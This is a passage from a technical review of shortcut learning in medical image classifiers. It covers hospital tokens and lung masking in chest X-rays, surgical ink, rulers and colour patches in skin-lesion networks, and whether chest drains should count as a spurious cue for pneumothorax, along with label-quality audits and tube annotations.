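Some of these scores are also suspiciously low. The single-hospital networks of Zech and colleagues never fell below 0.695 at a new hospital, whereas the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR averaged 0.52 on CheXpert, even though the same software labelled both collections. A cut-off chosen on the training hospital's data often flagged nearly everyone at other hospitals. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR. A difference in brightness or contrast between collections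 could shift every output in this way without any cue for disease.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the type of network. But the seven networks trained on CheXpert scored from 0.543 to 0.880 on PadChest, and each was trained with only one random seed. Bad labels could also contribute. When two radiologists checked 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, they agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels.

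### Hiding the lungs

Changing the hospital changes the patients, the machines and the labels at once. A masking test can use images from a single hospital and black out the part a radiologist would need. If a network can still detect the disease, it must be using other information in the image.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 PadChest images and five findings: pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion (fluid around the lung), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They took the lung outlines from a public set of machine-drawn masks and made five versions of every image:

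- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle

The team used rectangles because blacked-out lungs still show their shape and leave the heart visible between them. They trained five copies of a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested every network on every version.

Networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion. The baseline for these numbers should be higher than 0.5, because a simple model given only the patient's sex, birth year and the direction of the beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. Some of the signal left after masking may come from the patient's age and sex, which a network can estimate from the shoulders and soft tissue.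 Not all of it is spurious, since fluid collects around the lungs and may extend past the mask.

A radiology resident with five years' experience checked what a reader could legitimately see. The masked images without lungs included 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two. Both were in images masked along the outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves in view. The resident did not know the direction of the beam, which matters for judging heart size, and also found some of the full images hard to read.

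In the most quoted result, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, for all five findings. This is weaker evidence that the networks rely on cues outside the lungs than it seems, because the two masks do not disturb the image equally. The team compared the network's internal features for masked and full images, and the similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed and 0.76 with only the lungs left. Images showing only the lungs are much less like the full X-rays used in training, and that difference alone can lower a score.

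Sourget and colleagues also expected the networks trained on images with the lungs masked out to fail at another hospital. On ChestX-ray14 they did, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for the networks trained on full images. The test images were unmasked, so both the hospital and the type of image were new to the networks trained on masked images.

Masking also cannot reveal a cue inside the region of interest, as the team showed with photographs of the retina. Glaucoma damages the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and blacking out the disc reduced the network's AUROC to 0.58, as one would hope. But the size of the disc, which is not itself a sign of glaucoma, also had a large effect. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in the images of one class only, a network trained on discs alone separated the classes perfectly. A chest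 drain raises the same difficulty, since much of it lies over the lung and is masked along with it. Masking therefore suits tokens, text and borders better than drains. Developers can also use the border pixels during training as examples of what the network should ignore.

### Hospital identity in place of token labels

Neither Zech and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues labelled their collections for tokens. Rafferty and Rajan show text on example images from all four collections, but they used only the name of the collection. These studies use hospital identity as a proxy for the token.

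The hospital label is a free substitute with no labelling errors, but it combines several differences. "Mount Sinai" stands for a token, a scanner, a population of sick inpatients and a generous rule for counting pneumonia. If a correction method raises the worst-group score when the groups are defined by hospital, we can't tell which of these it corrected for. The label also ignores differences within a hospital, such as the inverted images from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

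Software could make tokens easier to label. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists text annotations among the known shortcuts and describes AutoQC, a free tool that summarises large X-ray collections and suggests images for manual review. A person would still have to decide which markers count as the cue. Even then, the token would be correlated with everything else about its hospital, so testing it separately means changing the token and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

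## Testing a cue on altered images: ink, rulers and patches on skin

Skin lesions suit this kind of test well because drawing beside a lesion doesn't change its diagnosis. A dermatologist can photograph a mole, draw beside it with a surgical pen and photograph it again. Researchers can also paste a mark into the first photograph, or paint over one that is already there. Each lesion is compared with itself, so differences between patients or in how hard the lesions are to diagnose cannot explain a change in the network's output.

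The pairs also fill all four groups. Every lesion appears once with the mark and once without, so the set has equal numbers of marked and unmarked moles, even if one kind is rare in a hospital's files.

### Surgical ink

Doctors often outline a suspicious lesion in ink before cutting it out, so ink can become a sign of what the doctor suspected. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a related risk, that doctors may be more likely to outline thick melanomas. (Melanoma is a dangerous cancer of the skin's pigment cells.)

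Winkler and colleagues tested the effect of ink on images of 130 lesions: 107 benign moles (nevi) and 23 melanomas. They ran the same trained network on three versions of each image. One had no ink, one had purple surgical ink near the lesion, either drawn on the skin or added electronically, and one was cropped closely around the lesion to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Specificity is the share of moles that the network classified as benign.

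| Version | Melanomas flagged | Moles cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and at least 41 moles that the network had classified as benign became false positives. Overall accuracy fell from 86% to 55%. The network classified fewer than half of the inked moles correctly. These moles are the misaligned group if ink was associated with melanoma in the training data.

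This network failed differently from the drain detector, which missed patients who had no drain. It recognised 22 of the 23 melanomas in images without ink, so it evidently did not need the ink to detect them. Ink raised a score that the network could already compute from the lesion, and the harm would fall on people with harmless moles, who might have them removed unnecessarily.

The AUROC fell by only 0.047, but this understates the problem. If ink raises all the scores by a similar amount, marking every image barely changes their order. In a clinic, only some lesions have ink, so it can raise a marked mole's score above an unmarked melanoma's. The AUROC for marked moles against unmarked melanomas would measure this directly and can be computed from a paired set.

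If cropping had removed only the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it reached 97%. A tight crop also cuts away other background and makes the lesion larger in the network's input, so the cropped version is not a clean control. Cropping also takes time, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) point out in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important parts of the image.

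The experiment measured sensitivity imprecisely because it included only 23 melanomas. One lesion changes the figure by more than four percentage points, and the 95% interval for the 100% sensitivity on inked images goes down to 85.7%.

Outsiders cannot check whether ink was correlated with melanoma in the images that trained Winkler's network, because the network and its training data are proprietary. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore had to recreate the bias. They took public images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), removed the benign lesions with ink and duplicated the malignant ones with ink until their own network produced similar false alarms on Winkler's test images. This shows that a training set skewed in this way is enough to cause the false alarms, although they may have had another cause in Winkler's network.

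### Rulers and scale bars

Clinicians measure lesions that worry them, which links rulers to cancer in much the same way as ink. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) reported that a classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In the images used, malignant lesions were more likely to have a ruler beside them. The finding came from ordinary photographs, in which the lesions with rulers may also have looked more suspicious. Separating the effect of the ruler from that of the lesion's appearance requires images of the same lesion with and without the ruler.

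Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, made that comparison with Moleanalyzer pro, a product already on the market whose network had been trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They made six copies of each photograph, each with a different manufacturer's scale bar pasted in, and kept a version without a bar, for a total of 910 images.

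On images without a scale bar, the network flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas and classified 94 of the 107 moles as benign, with an AUROC of 0.953. None of the six scale bars changed the sensitivity significantly, but four lowered the specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network called all 107 moles malignant. Only two bars lowered the AUROC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is almost chance.

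At least two bars caused many false alarms without significantly worsening the ranking of images, so a developer who checked only the AUROC with those bars present could have missed the fault. A test with only one manufacturer's bar could have found either no effect or a complete failure, depending on which one the researchers picked.

Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless developers have taken measures against the effect. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reply that changing the habits of every dermatologist is unrealistic and might make the dermatologists themselves less accurate. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found rulers in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in the public ISIC 2019 collection (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). They did not break the counts down by diagnosis, so the counts don't show how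 well either mark predicts melanoma there.

Heat maps are a poor substitute for the paired test. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that heat maps for HAM10000, another public collection of dermoscopic images, repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. But it attributes this to the mapping method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. A heat map could therefore highlight a ruler even if removing it would not change the model's diagnosis.

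### Coloured patches

Some images in the ISIC archive show a brightly coloured oval patch, also called a colour calibration chart, on the skin beside the lesion. These patches occur only in images of benign lesions. Most come from a study of moles in children, in whom melanoma is very rare, so a patch marks the study the picture came from. This makes it more like the hospital token on an X-ray than like ink, since no clinician put it there out of suspicion.

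Ink and rulers make a network more likely to call a lesion melanoma, while a patch should make it more likely to call one benign. The dangerous case is therefore a melanoma with a patch beside it, but the archive has no such images. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, made them by inserting patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They also removed patches from photographs of benign lesions, using software to fill the area with plausible skin. Their classifier, a standard image network called VGG16, partly relied on the patch when it called a lesion benign, and it missed significantly more cancers after they added patches.

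Benign lesions without a patch are easy to find in the archive, but malignant lesions with a patch are absent (the COVID-19 collections also had an empty group). Re-sorting the archive therefore cannot test a model on malignant lesions with patches. The paired test can, by adding patches to images of malignant lesions, but every score for that group then comes from artificial images.

A melanoma with one of these patches is also unlikely to appear in a clinic that doesn't use them. The more realistic harm is that a network trained on the archive can lower its loss on many easy benign cases without learning anything about moles. Its test score goes up too if the test set contains patches.

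### Hiding the lesion instead of the mark

All these experiments start from a mark that someone already suspects, but the masking test from chest X-rays does not. On skin images, the test hides the lesion and keeps the surroundings. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, followed up a test of this kind that Bissoto and others had published in 2019. In the 2019 test, the researchers trained networks on three kinds of altered image, with the lesion blacked out along its outline, covered by a black rectangle, or covered by a rectangle that hid at least 70% of the picture.

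The follow-up repeated each version with everything outside the lesion replaced by the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same surroundings. The networks were trained on ISIC images and tested separately on other ISIC images and on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. The table gives mean AUROCs over ten runs.

| What the network saw | ISIC, real surroundings | ISIC, averaged surroundings | Atlas, real surroundings | Atlas, averaged surroundings |
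|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Rectangle over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

The best-known result is the AUROC of 0.711 at the bottom of the first column, from networks that never saw a lesion. In the second column, lesions blacked out along their outlines on averaged surroundings, which leaves only a silhouette, gave 0.727. Size and an irregular border are real signs of melanoma, so much of the 0.773 for blacked-out lesions with their real surroundings may be legitimate. Rectangles hide the border but can still reveal something about size. With the lesions covered by rectangles, replacing the averaged surroundings with the real ones raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.11, which is a better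 estimate of what the surroundings add than the 0.711 itself.

Not all of that addition is spurious, because dermatologists also consider sun damage and other pigmented spots in the skin around a lesion. Bissoto and colleagues accept that the background may hold legitimate information. The coloured patches cannot explain the results on the Atlas, because its images have none.

These networks also had only the surroundings to learn from. Their scores show that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on whole images would use it, since that network could also learn from the lesion. The paired ink test checks whether such a network uses ink, but it doesn't test other cues in the surroundings.

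In a follow-up to the 2019 study, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds of mark by hand and found that each had only a modest correlation with malignancy. This gives little support to *CAMEO*, which cites the 2019 result as evidence that the diagnosis depended on rulers, ink, hair and frame borders. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks may combine several weak cues, but think it more likely that the networks use cues that are hard to find, such as slight differences in equipment that people can't see.

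### Drawn marks and pasted marks

Testing real ink on skin requires a second photograph, which will differ from the first in more than the ink. HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime* reports on a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which consecutive photographs of the same lesion, or simple changes such as rotating the picture, led to wrong diagnoses for up to 22% of images. The test therefore needs a control pair of photographs of each lesion without ink. Chance differences between photographs probably don't explain the ink effect, because a net 38% of the moles moved in the same direction, and chance differences should move some each way.

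Pasting a mark onto an image changes only the pixels it covers, so the test needs no second photograph. But the mark may have the wrong lighting, sharpness or position, and a network may respond to these flaws instead of the ruler. Winkler and colleagues checked this for their scale bars and, according to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, found no statistically significant difference between pasted and real ones. That is reassuring, but the comparison may have been too small to detect a difference.

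Even when an added mark looks perfectly realistic, the test doesn't show why the network responds to it. The network may have learned to associate rulers with melanoma, or it may be responding to an unfamiliar object, such as a manufacturer's scale bar it has never seen. Both would produce false alarms, but the remedies differ. Giving more weight to the rare groups in the training set addresses a learned association, whereas an unfamiliar bar calls for training images that contain it. The patches are the clearest case of a learned association, since they appear only with benign lesions in the archive and the network's errors went in the direction that this predicts. For the scale bars, it remains unclear which explanation is right.

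### Marks that nobody thought to test

Researchers had to suspect that ink affected a classifier before they could test it by drawing ink on patients. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this limitation by using generative models to alter skin images in ways that changed a classifier's output. Dermatologists then described what had changed in the images. The study covered five classifiers.

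Some of the cues that influenced the classifiers were reasonable. Darker pigmentation could lead a classifier to call a benign lesion malignant, and a dermatologist would probably have taken a biopsy in such a case too. *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, reports that one or more of the classifiers were also influenced by hair and the pinkness of the skin around the lesion. Neither is on the usual list of marks, and dermatologists would typically consider neither medically relevant.

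This approach widens the search but gives up some of the control that makes a paired test convincing, because a generative model can change several things at once. A picture with pinker skin, for example, may also have a slightly different lesion. It makes sense to use the generated images to pick a candidate, and then to change only that feature in a set of real photographs. Neither step will expose a cue that people can't see, because the dermatologists would have nothing to describe. Developers have to go back to comparing cameras and clinics to find the slight differences in equipment that Bissoto and colleagues suspect.

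## Deciding whether a treatment mark is a spurious cue or a wrong target

Developers who discover that a network relies on chest drains still have to decide whether the fault is in the network or in the diagnosis label. If the network is at fault, they need drain labels and a training method that stops it from using drains. If the diagnosis label is at fault, a network that ignores drains will still be doing the wrong task. Radiologists' time is expensive, so it makes sense to settle this before asking them to label images.

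### Ignore the drain, change the label or use the drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the usual reason for ignoring the drain, that it is a "non-causal" feature. On this view, a good model gives the same lungs the same score with or without the drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues separately object that the pneumothorax label groups treated patients with untreated ones, who are in far more danger. Even a network that ignored drains could get most of its correct answers on treated patients. They worry that a regulator might approve such a network based on its overall score. A label for untreated pneumothorax would address this objection.

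There is also a case for letting the model use the drain. Doctors usually insert a drain because there is air in the chest, and the lung may take days to re-expand, so a patient with a drain is more likely than others to have some air left. The hand-labelled Munich images support this, with tubes in 73% of the images that showed air and 13% of those that didn't, a ratio of 5.6. Pneumothorax was far more frequent in that set than on an ordinary ward, but the ratio may still hold on a ward. If 5% of a ward's X-rays show a pneumothorax, a ratio of 5.6 implies about 23% among patients with a tube and under 2% among the rest. A drain is therefore evidence of an earlier diagnosis and, less reliably, of remaining air.

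### The causal order

A drain appears on an X-ray only after someone has diagnosed the disease and treated it. The drain then lets the air out, so how strongly it predicts air on a particular X-ray depends on how long it has been in and how soon staff remove it. Doctors also use drains for fluid around the lung and after chest surgery, when there may be no pneumothorax.

A hospital's metal token has no such connection with the disease. The hospital supplies the token and, separately, may have sicker patients than other hospitals. Moving a patient to another hospital would change the token but not the patient's lungs. Developers can deal with this cue without redefining pneumonia, and they can account for a hospital's prevalence by adjusting the cut-off there rather than inferring the prevalence from the image.

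Ink is a harder case because clinicians apply it before the diagnosis, and it reflects their skilled opinion of the lesion. But a dermatologist who consults a program wants a second opinion, and a program that relies on ink repeats the judgment of whoever marked the lesion.

| Cue | How it gets into the image | When it appears | What weakens its link with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Disease, then treatment, then image | After the diagnosis | Drains that stay in after the lung re-expands, or that doctors insert for fluid |
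| Hospital token | Hospital, then image | Whether or not there is disease | A change in which hospitals supply the cases |
| Surgical ink | Suspicious lesion, then clinician's judgement, then image | Before the diagnosis | Clinicians who mark lesions for other reasons |

The dispute about the label therefore arises mainly with treatment marks. A drain can divide diseased patients into two groups with different clinical needs, which a token cannot do.

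### A ward with and without drains

A hypothetical surgical ward shows how much the choice matters. The ward X-rays 500 patients, 100 of whom have a drain. Thirty of those 100 still have air in the chest (a pneumothorax), and ten of the other 400 have an untreated pneumothorax. Suppose a network detects a rim of air in 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and wrongly detects one in 10% of the others, whether or not they have a drain.

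| | Drain | No drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Pneumothorax | 30 (30%) | 10 (2.5%) | 40 (8%) |
| Rim detected, pneumothorax present | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Rim detected, no pneumothorax | 7 | 39 | 46 |
| Chance of pneumothorax if a rim is detected | 77% | 17% | 41% |

A network that ignores the drain would give every patient with a rim a 41% chance of pneumothorax. Those who want the drain ignored would judge the network by its performance in each group, and it does well, detecting the rim in 80% of pneumothoraces both with and without a drain. But among patients with a rim, 41% is much too low for those with a drain and much too high for those without.

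A network that uses both the drain and the rim would correctly output 77% and 17%. Its AUROC for any pneumothorax would be 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the rim alone. This gain holds as long as the ward's habits stay the same. If another hospital leaves drains in for longer, so that only ten of its 100 drained patients still have air, the true chance of pneumothorax with a drain and a rim falls to 47%, but the network still outputs 77%. Those who favour using the drain should therefore check calibration at each hospital, separately for patients with and without a drain.

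The better AUROC does not help the untreated patients, who are in the most danger. If the ward reads its X-rays in order of the network's output, the 31 patients with both a drain and a rim come first, and 24 of them have a pneumothorax that doctors are already treating. The eight detectable untreated cases come later. An alarm set at 50% would go off for all 31 patients and for none of the eight untreated cases. Although the network's probabilities would be correct, it would be useless for finding new cases.

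Changing the target makes the ten untreated pneumothoraces the only positives. If developers count all 100 images that show a drain as negatives, the network can use a drain as a cue for a negative label. Combining this cue with the rim would give an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 among the 400 patients without a drain. The increase would come from easy negatives, not from better reading of the lungs, so a score for untreated pneumothorax should include only patients without a drain.

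The drain can improve a network's ranking of patients only when some of them have a drain and others do not. Patients arriving at an emergency department hardly ever have one, and in a follow-up of drained patients everyone has had one. Using the drain is therefore most justified in a mixed population, such as an intensive care unit, and only if the purpose is to report all the air in the chest, treated or not.

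### What the pneumothorax labels record

The argument for a new target assumes that the existing label correctly identifies pneumothorax and merely mixes two groups. But radiologists who checked the labels found many errors, which may not be spread evenly across the two groups.

Oakden-Rayner audited about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and the bone X-ray collection MURA. AuntMinnie's *Study: Public image datasets may have QC issues*, a trade-press account, reports that the precision of the ChestX-ray14 labels was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. His percentages for pneumothorax imply that the label was right on 39 of the 40 labelled images with a drain, but on only six of the ten without one.

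Air was still visible in nearly all of the drained images in that sample. If the sample is typical, most drained images show a pneumothorax that has not yet healed. The errors are among the images without a drain, the group most important for a program meant to find new cases.

*Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* reports that the 5,302 ChestX-ray14 images labelled as pneumothorax include some without one. Two emergency medicine specialists therefore reviewed the images in random order until they had 1,000 that did show a pneumothorax. This removed false positives, but because they checked only images labelled positive, they could not find a pneumothorax that the original labelling software had missed.

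The SIIM-ACR collection, named after the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and the American College of Radiology, went further and recorded where the air was. Its images come from the same NIH archive. Experts annotated them and adjudicated the results for a public competition in 2019, in which entrants had to outline each pneumothorax. An expert must see air to outline it, so a patient whose lung has re-expanded should count as negative even if the drain is still in place. The outlines do not distinguish treated from untreated cases, so they correct the label without changing the target.

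The collection's makers also tried having experts review annotations produced by a machine learning model. This seemed to speed up the work. The model had relatively high sensitivity but poorer specificity, so it marked many pneumothoraces that were not there. Experts can delete a false outline, but they may look less carefully where the model marks nothing. If the model had learned to rely on drains, it would miss mostly undrained cases. The overall sensitivity does not show whether this happened.

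The two radiologists who reviewed labels for Rafferty and Rajan agreed with a much smaller share of pneumothorax labels than in the ChestX-ray14 audit. Each reviewed 20 images labelled as pneumothorax from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from CheXpert. They agreed with six and eight of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with four and eight of the CheXpert labels. With only 20 images, agreement of 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 54%, but even 54% is far below 90%.

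Software errors explain many of the disagreements across the six labels combined. One image had the label "pneumonia" because its report said there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Among the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the written report supported the radiologist in 64 cases and the label in five. The breakdown for MIMIC-CXR shows the same pattern, although its categories add up to 74 images rather than the stated 71.

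Pneumothorax is partly an exception. On MIMIC-CXR, the reports supported the label mainly where a radiologist had replaced pneumothorax or pneumonia with fluid around the lung. Some of those patients may have had both, and a reader asked for a corrected diagnosis might name only the more obvious one. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, most often on subtle findings such as pneumothorax. Rafferty and Rajan did not split the 20 images by drain, so their figures show that the label is unreliable but not which group is affected more.

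### Image-read and report-read labels

Even if the software were corrected, the labels could legitimately record either what a radiologist sees on the X-ray or what the original report concluded. The two can differ because the report's writer may have known, for example, that the patient had a collapsed lung yesterday and has had a drain since this morning.

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, compared the two references directly on 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with a frontal X-ray and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports or any clinical history, and a senior radiologist resolved their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images. The team labelled another 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR similarly, but without the senior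 radiologist.

In the Cambridge studies, the radiologists' image labels and the reports each included findings that the other lacked. Across 12 types of finding, the reports were negative for 469 of the 794 findings that the radiologists had marked on the images (59%), and the image labels were negative for 245 of the 618 findings in the reports (40%).

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, the two report readers had a kappa of 0.94, but the kappa between the image labels and the report labels was only about 0.22. The adjudicating radiologist explained that consolidation can be hard to tell from general haziness without the patient's history. For fluid around the lung, which is easier to see, the kappa between the image labels and the report labels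 was about 0.55.

The choice of reference labels also changed which model looked best. The model that ranked first for consolidation against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels, though rankings for fluid around the lung hardly changed. The best-scoring debiasing method may likewise depend on who supplied the labels, which could mislead developers who choose a method by its score.

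Pneumothorax was too rare for this analysis, which Fytas and colleagues limited to findings with at least 50 positive cases. In Cambridge, the resolved image labels included four pneumothoraces, while the two report readers found seven and eight. In MIMIC-CXR, the image readers marked 15 and 13, while the reports yielded 23 from their "findings" sections and 13 from their "impression" sections, where the radiologist sums up. These counts are consistent with reports mentioning pneumothoraces that are hard to see on the image alone, but they are far too small to prove it.

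Fytas and colleagues argue that image labels reflect what a reader can recover from the X-ray, while report labels reflect an interpretation that draws on the clinical context. Their argument carries over to drains. A report-mined label for a patient with a drain may partly record the patient's history, in which case the drain would predict the label for reasons unrelated to visible air. A network tested against that label would then get credit for inferring the history from the drain.

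### Choosing a remedy

Redefining the target suits a program meant to find patients who need action, but the new definition has to follow the clinical need closely. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* defines its target by size, on the reasoning that larger pneumothoraces are the potential emergencies. Size is a sensible target for urgency, but it would not remove the drain cue, because tubes were about equally common at every size in the Munich images. A developer who wants to find untreated cases has to include treatment status in the definition.

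Excluding treated patients is the simplest way to do that. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out images with thoracic drains and reported AUROCs above 0.94 for two detection systems. It contrasts this with an earlier detector that had an AUROC of 0.92 when about half of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, and that may have learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. These results come from different images, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of exclusion. A better reason for exclusion is that a network cannot learn to link drains with pneumothorax if no training image contains a drain.

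Excluding X-rays that show a drain suits a program that sorts X-rays before anyone has treated the patient. The exclusion must cover both classes, because if only the drained pneumothoraces were removed, drains would appear only on negative images and become a cue for the absence of pneumothorax. Exclusion also discards data, including 30 of the 40 pneumothoraces on the invented ward. A program trained this way should not run on patients with a drain, whose lung can collapse again if the tube blocks or slips, so a person or other software has to keep their X-rays out of the queue.

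Relabelling from the image fits cases where the target is right but the labels are wrong. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes this approach for four findings, including pneumothorax, that its radiologists considered important and suited to diagnosis from an X-ray. Panels of board-certified radiologists settled the labels on thousands of test images. Better training labels may help too. Health Imaging reports that pneumothorax detectors trained on NIH images by Hallinan and colleagues in Singapore did significantly better with radiologists' labels than with the original text-mined ones, especially on images from other hospitals.

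Relabelling does not remove the drain cue and may strengthen it. Deleting the five wrong labels in the ChestX-ray14 audit would raise the share of pneumothorax images with a drain from 80% to 87%. The new labels may also depend on more than the image. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, annotators settled doubtful cases by checking the patient's history and earlier imaging. That is good clinical practice, but it could make a borderline rim more likely to count as a pneumothorax when the patient has just had a drain.

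Developers can also add a drain label to the training data, as the developers of the product that Seah and colleagues tested did. This is a smaller change than a new target and can be combined with any of these remedies. A network that has learned to label drains can still use them as evidence for pneumothorax, so developers would need to test for that.

The remaining option is to keep the pneumothorax label and balance the groups by sampling or weighting the images so that a drain no longer predicts the label. This suits a program whose users want it to report any visible pneumothorax, treated or not, without the drain influencing the answer. Balancing requires labels that are accurate within each group. In the ChestX-ray14 audit, giving images without a drain half of the total weight would raise the share of wrong positive labels from 10% to about 21%.

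Balancing also miscalibrates the network's output. On the invented ward, a network trained on equally weighted groups would give every patient with a rim an 89% chance of pneumothorax, when the true figures are 77% with a drain and 17% without. Developers would have to recalibrate it by group before anyone treated its output as a probability. Balancing and recalibration both require drain labels on healthy images as well as diseased ones.

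## Labelling which images contain the cue

The public X-ray collections rarely record which images contain a drain or another cue. Researchers have labelled images by hand, extracted labels from radiologists' reports, or trained networks to detect the cue. The labels vary widely in number and in how well they have been checked.

Clicking costs less than the rest of the work of labelling by hand. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* that a yes-or-no label takes one click and an outline takes about 45. At one second per click and $100 an hour for the clinician, 10,000 yes-or-no labels would cost about $280, and outlines would cost $12,200 more. Their estimate is for marking disease, but marking a cue takes as many clicks.

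The estimate leaves out the time spent looking for rare images, which can be far longer. In the hand-labelled Munich set, 13% of patients without a pneumothorax had a tube, so a reader would have to look at about 770 X-rays of such patients to find 100 with a tube. At the 5% rate assumed in the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, the reader would have to look at 2,000.

### Hand labels on chest X-rays

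Drains are easier to recognise than most diseases, so people without medical training may be able to label them. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, gave the job to two data science students, who first studied guides to the appearance of tubes. The images came from two collections:

- 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images with a pneumothorax label, after the team had set aside 1,592 that a radiologist had already marked for drains, along with other images of the same patients
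- 1,011 PadChest images whose existing labels mentioned a chest drain, a tracheostomy tube (a breathing tube through the neck), an endotracheal tube (a breathing tube down the windpipe) or a nasogastric tube (a tube through the nose to the stomach)

Each student independently scored every image 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, from certainly no tube to certainly a tube. They could also mark an image as invalid, for example if it was not a frontal X-ray. The team kept only the images on which both students were certain, 3,543 of the 3,709 from ChestX-ray14. The 166 dropped images probably include some of the faintest drains, so the set is slightly easier than the original collection. The public release, *NEATX* (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays; Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2025), also contains each student's raw scores, which should let others put doubtful images back.

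The published agreement with experts is indirect. The ChestX-ray14 part of NEATX excludes every image the radiologist had marked, so the two sets of labels cannot be compared image by image. The team instead trained drain detectors on the students' labels and tested them against the radiologist's. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on the first portion of the radiologist's labels and 0.896 on the rest. The second figure is safer, because Cheplygina and colleagues write that the students had no access to the radiologist's labels but also that they received the first portion for training.

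Even that number is a better measure of the detector than of the students. Another of the four network types they tried had an AUROC of only 0.62 on the same images and labels. A detector can also be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random labelling errors tend to cancel out.

For PadChest, the team could compare the students' labels with the existing ones image by image. Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for chest drains, with only moderate agreement on the other two. But physicians had assigned only 9.6% of the existing labels, by reading the reports, and software had extracted the rest. Some of the disagreement may come from tubes that the students saw but that were missing from the reports.

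Every image in the ChestX-ray14 part of NEATX is labelled as having a pneumothorax, so this part cannot supply the group of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax.

The earlier labels in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) have the same gap. Two data science students labelled CheXpert images independently, discussed their disagreements, and discarded any image they could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. Networks trained on other CheXpert images had a mean AUROC of 0.85 on pneumothorax with a drain, 0.77 on pneumothorax without one, and 0.81 on an equal mixture of the two. The non-expert labels were therefore good enough to reproduce the drain effect in another collection. In all three tests, the healthy images had no drains.

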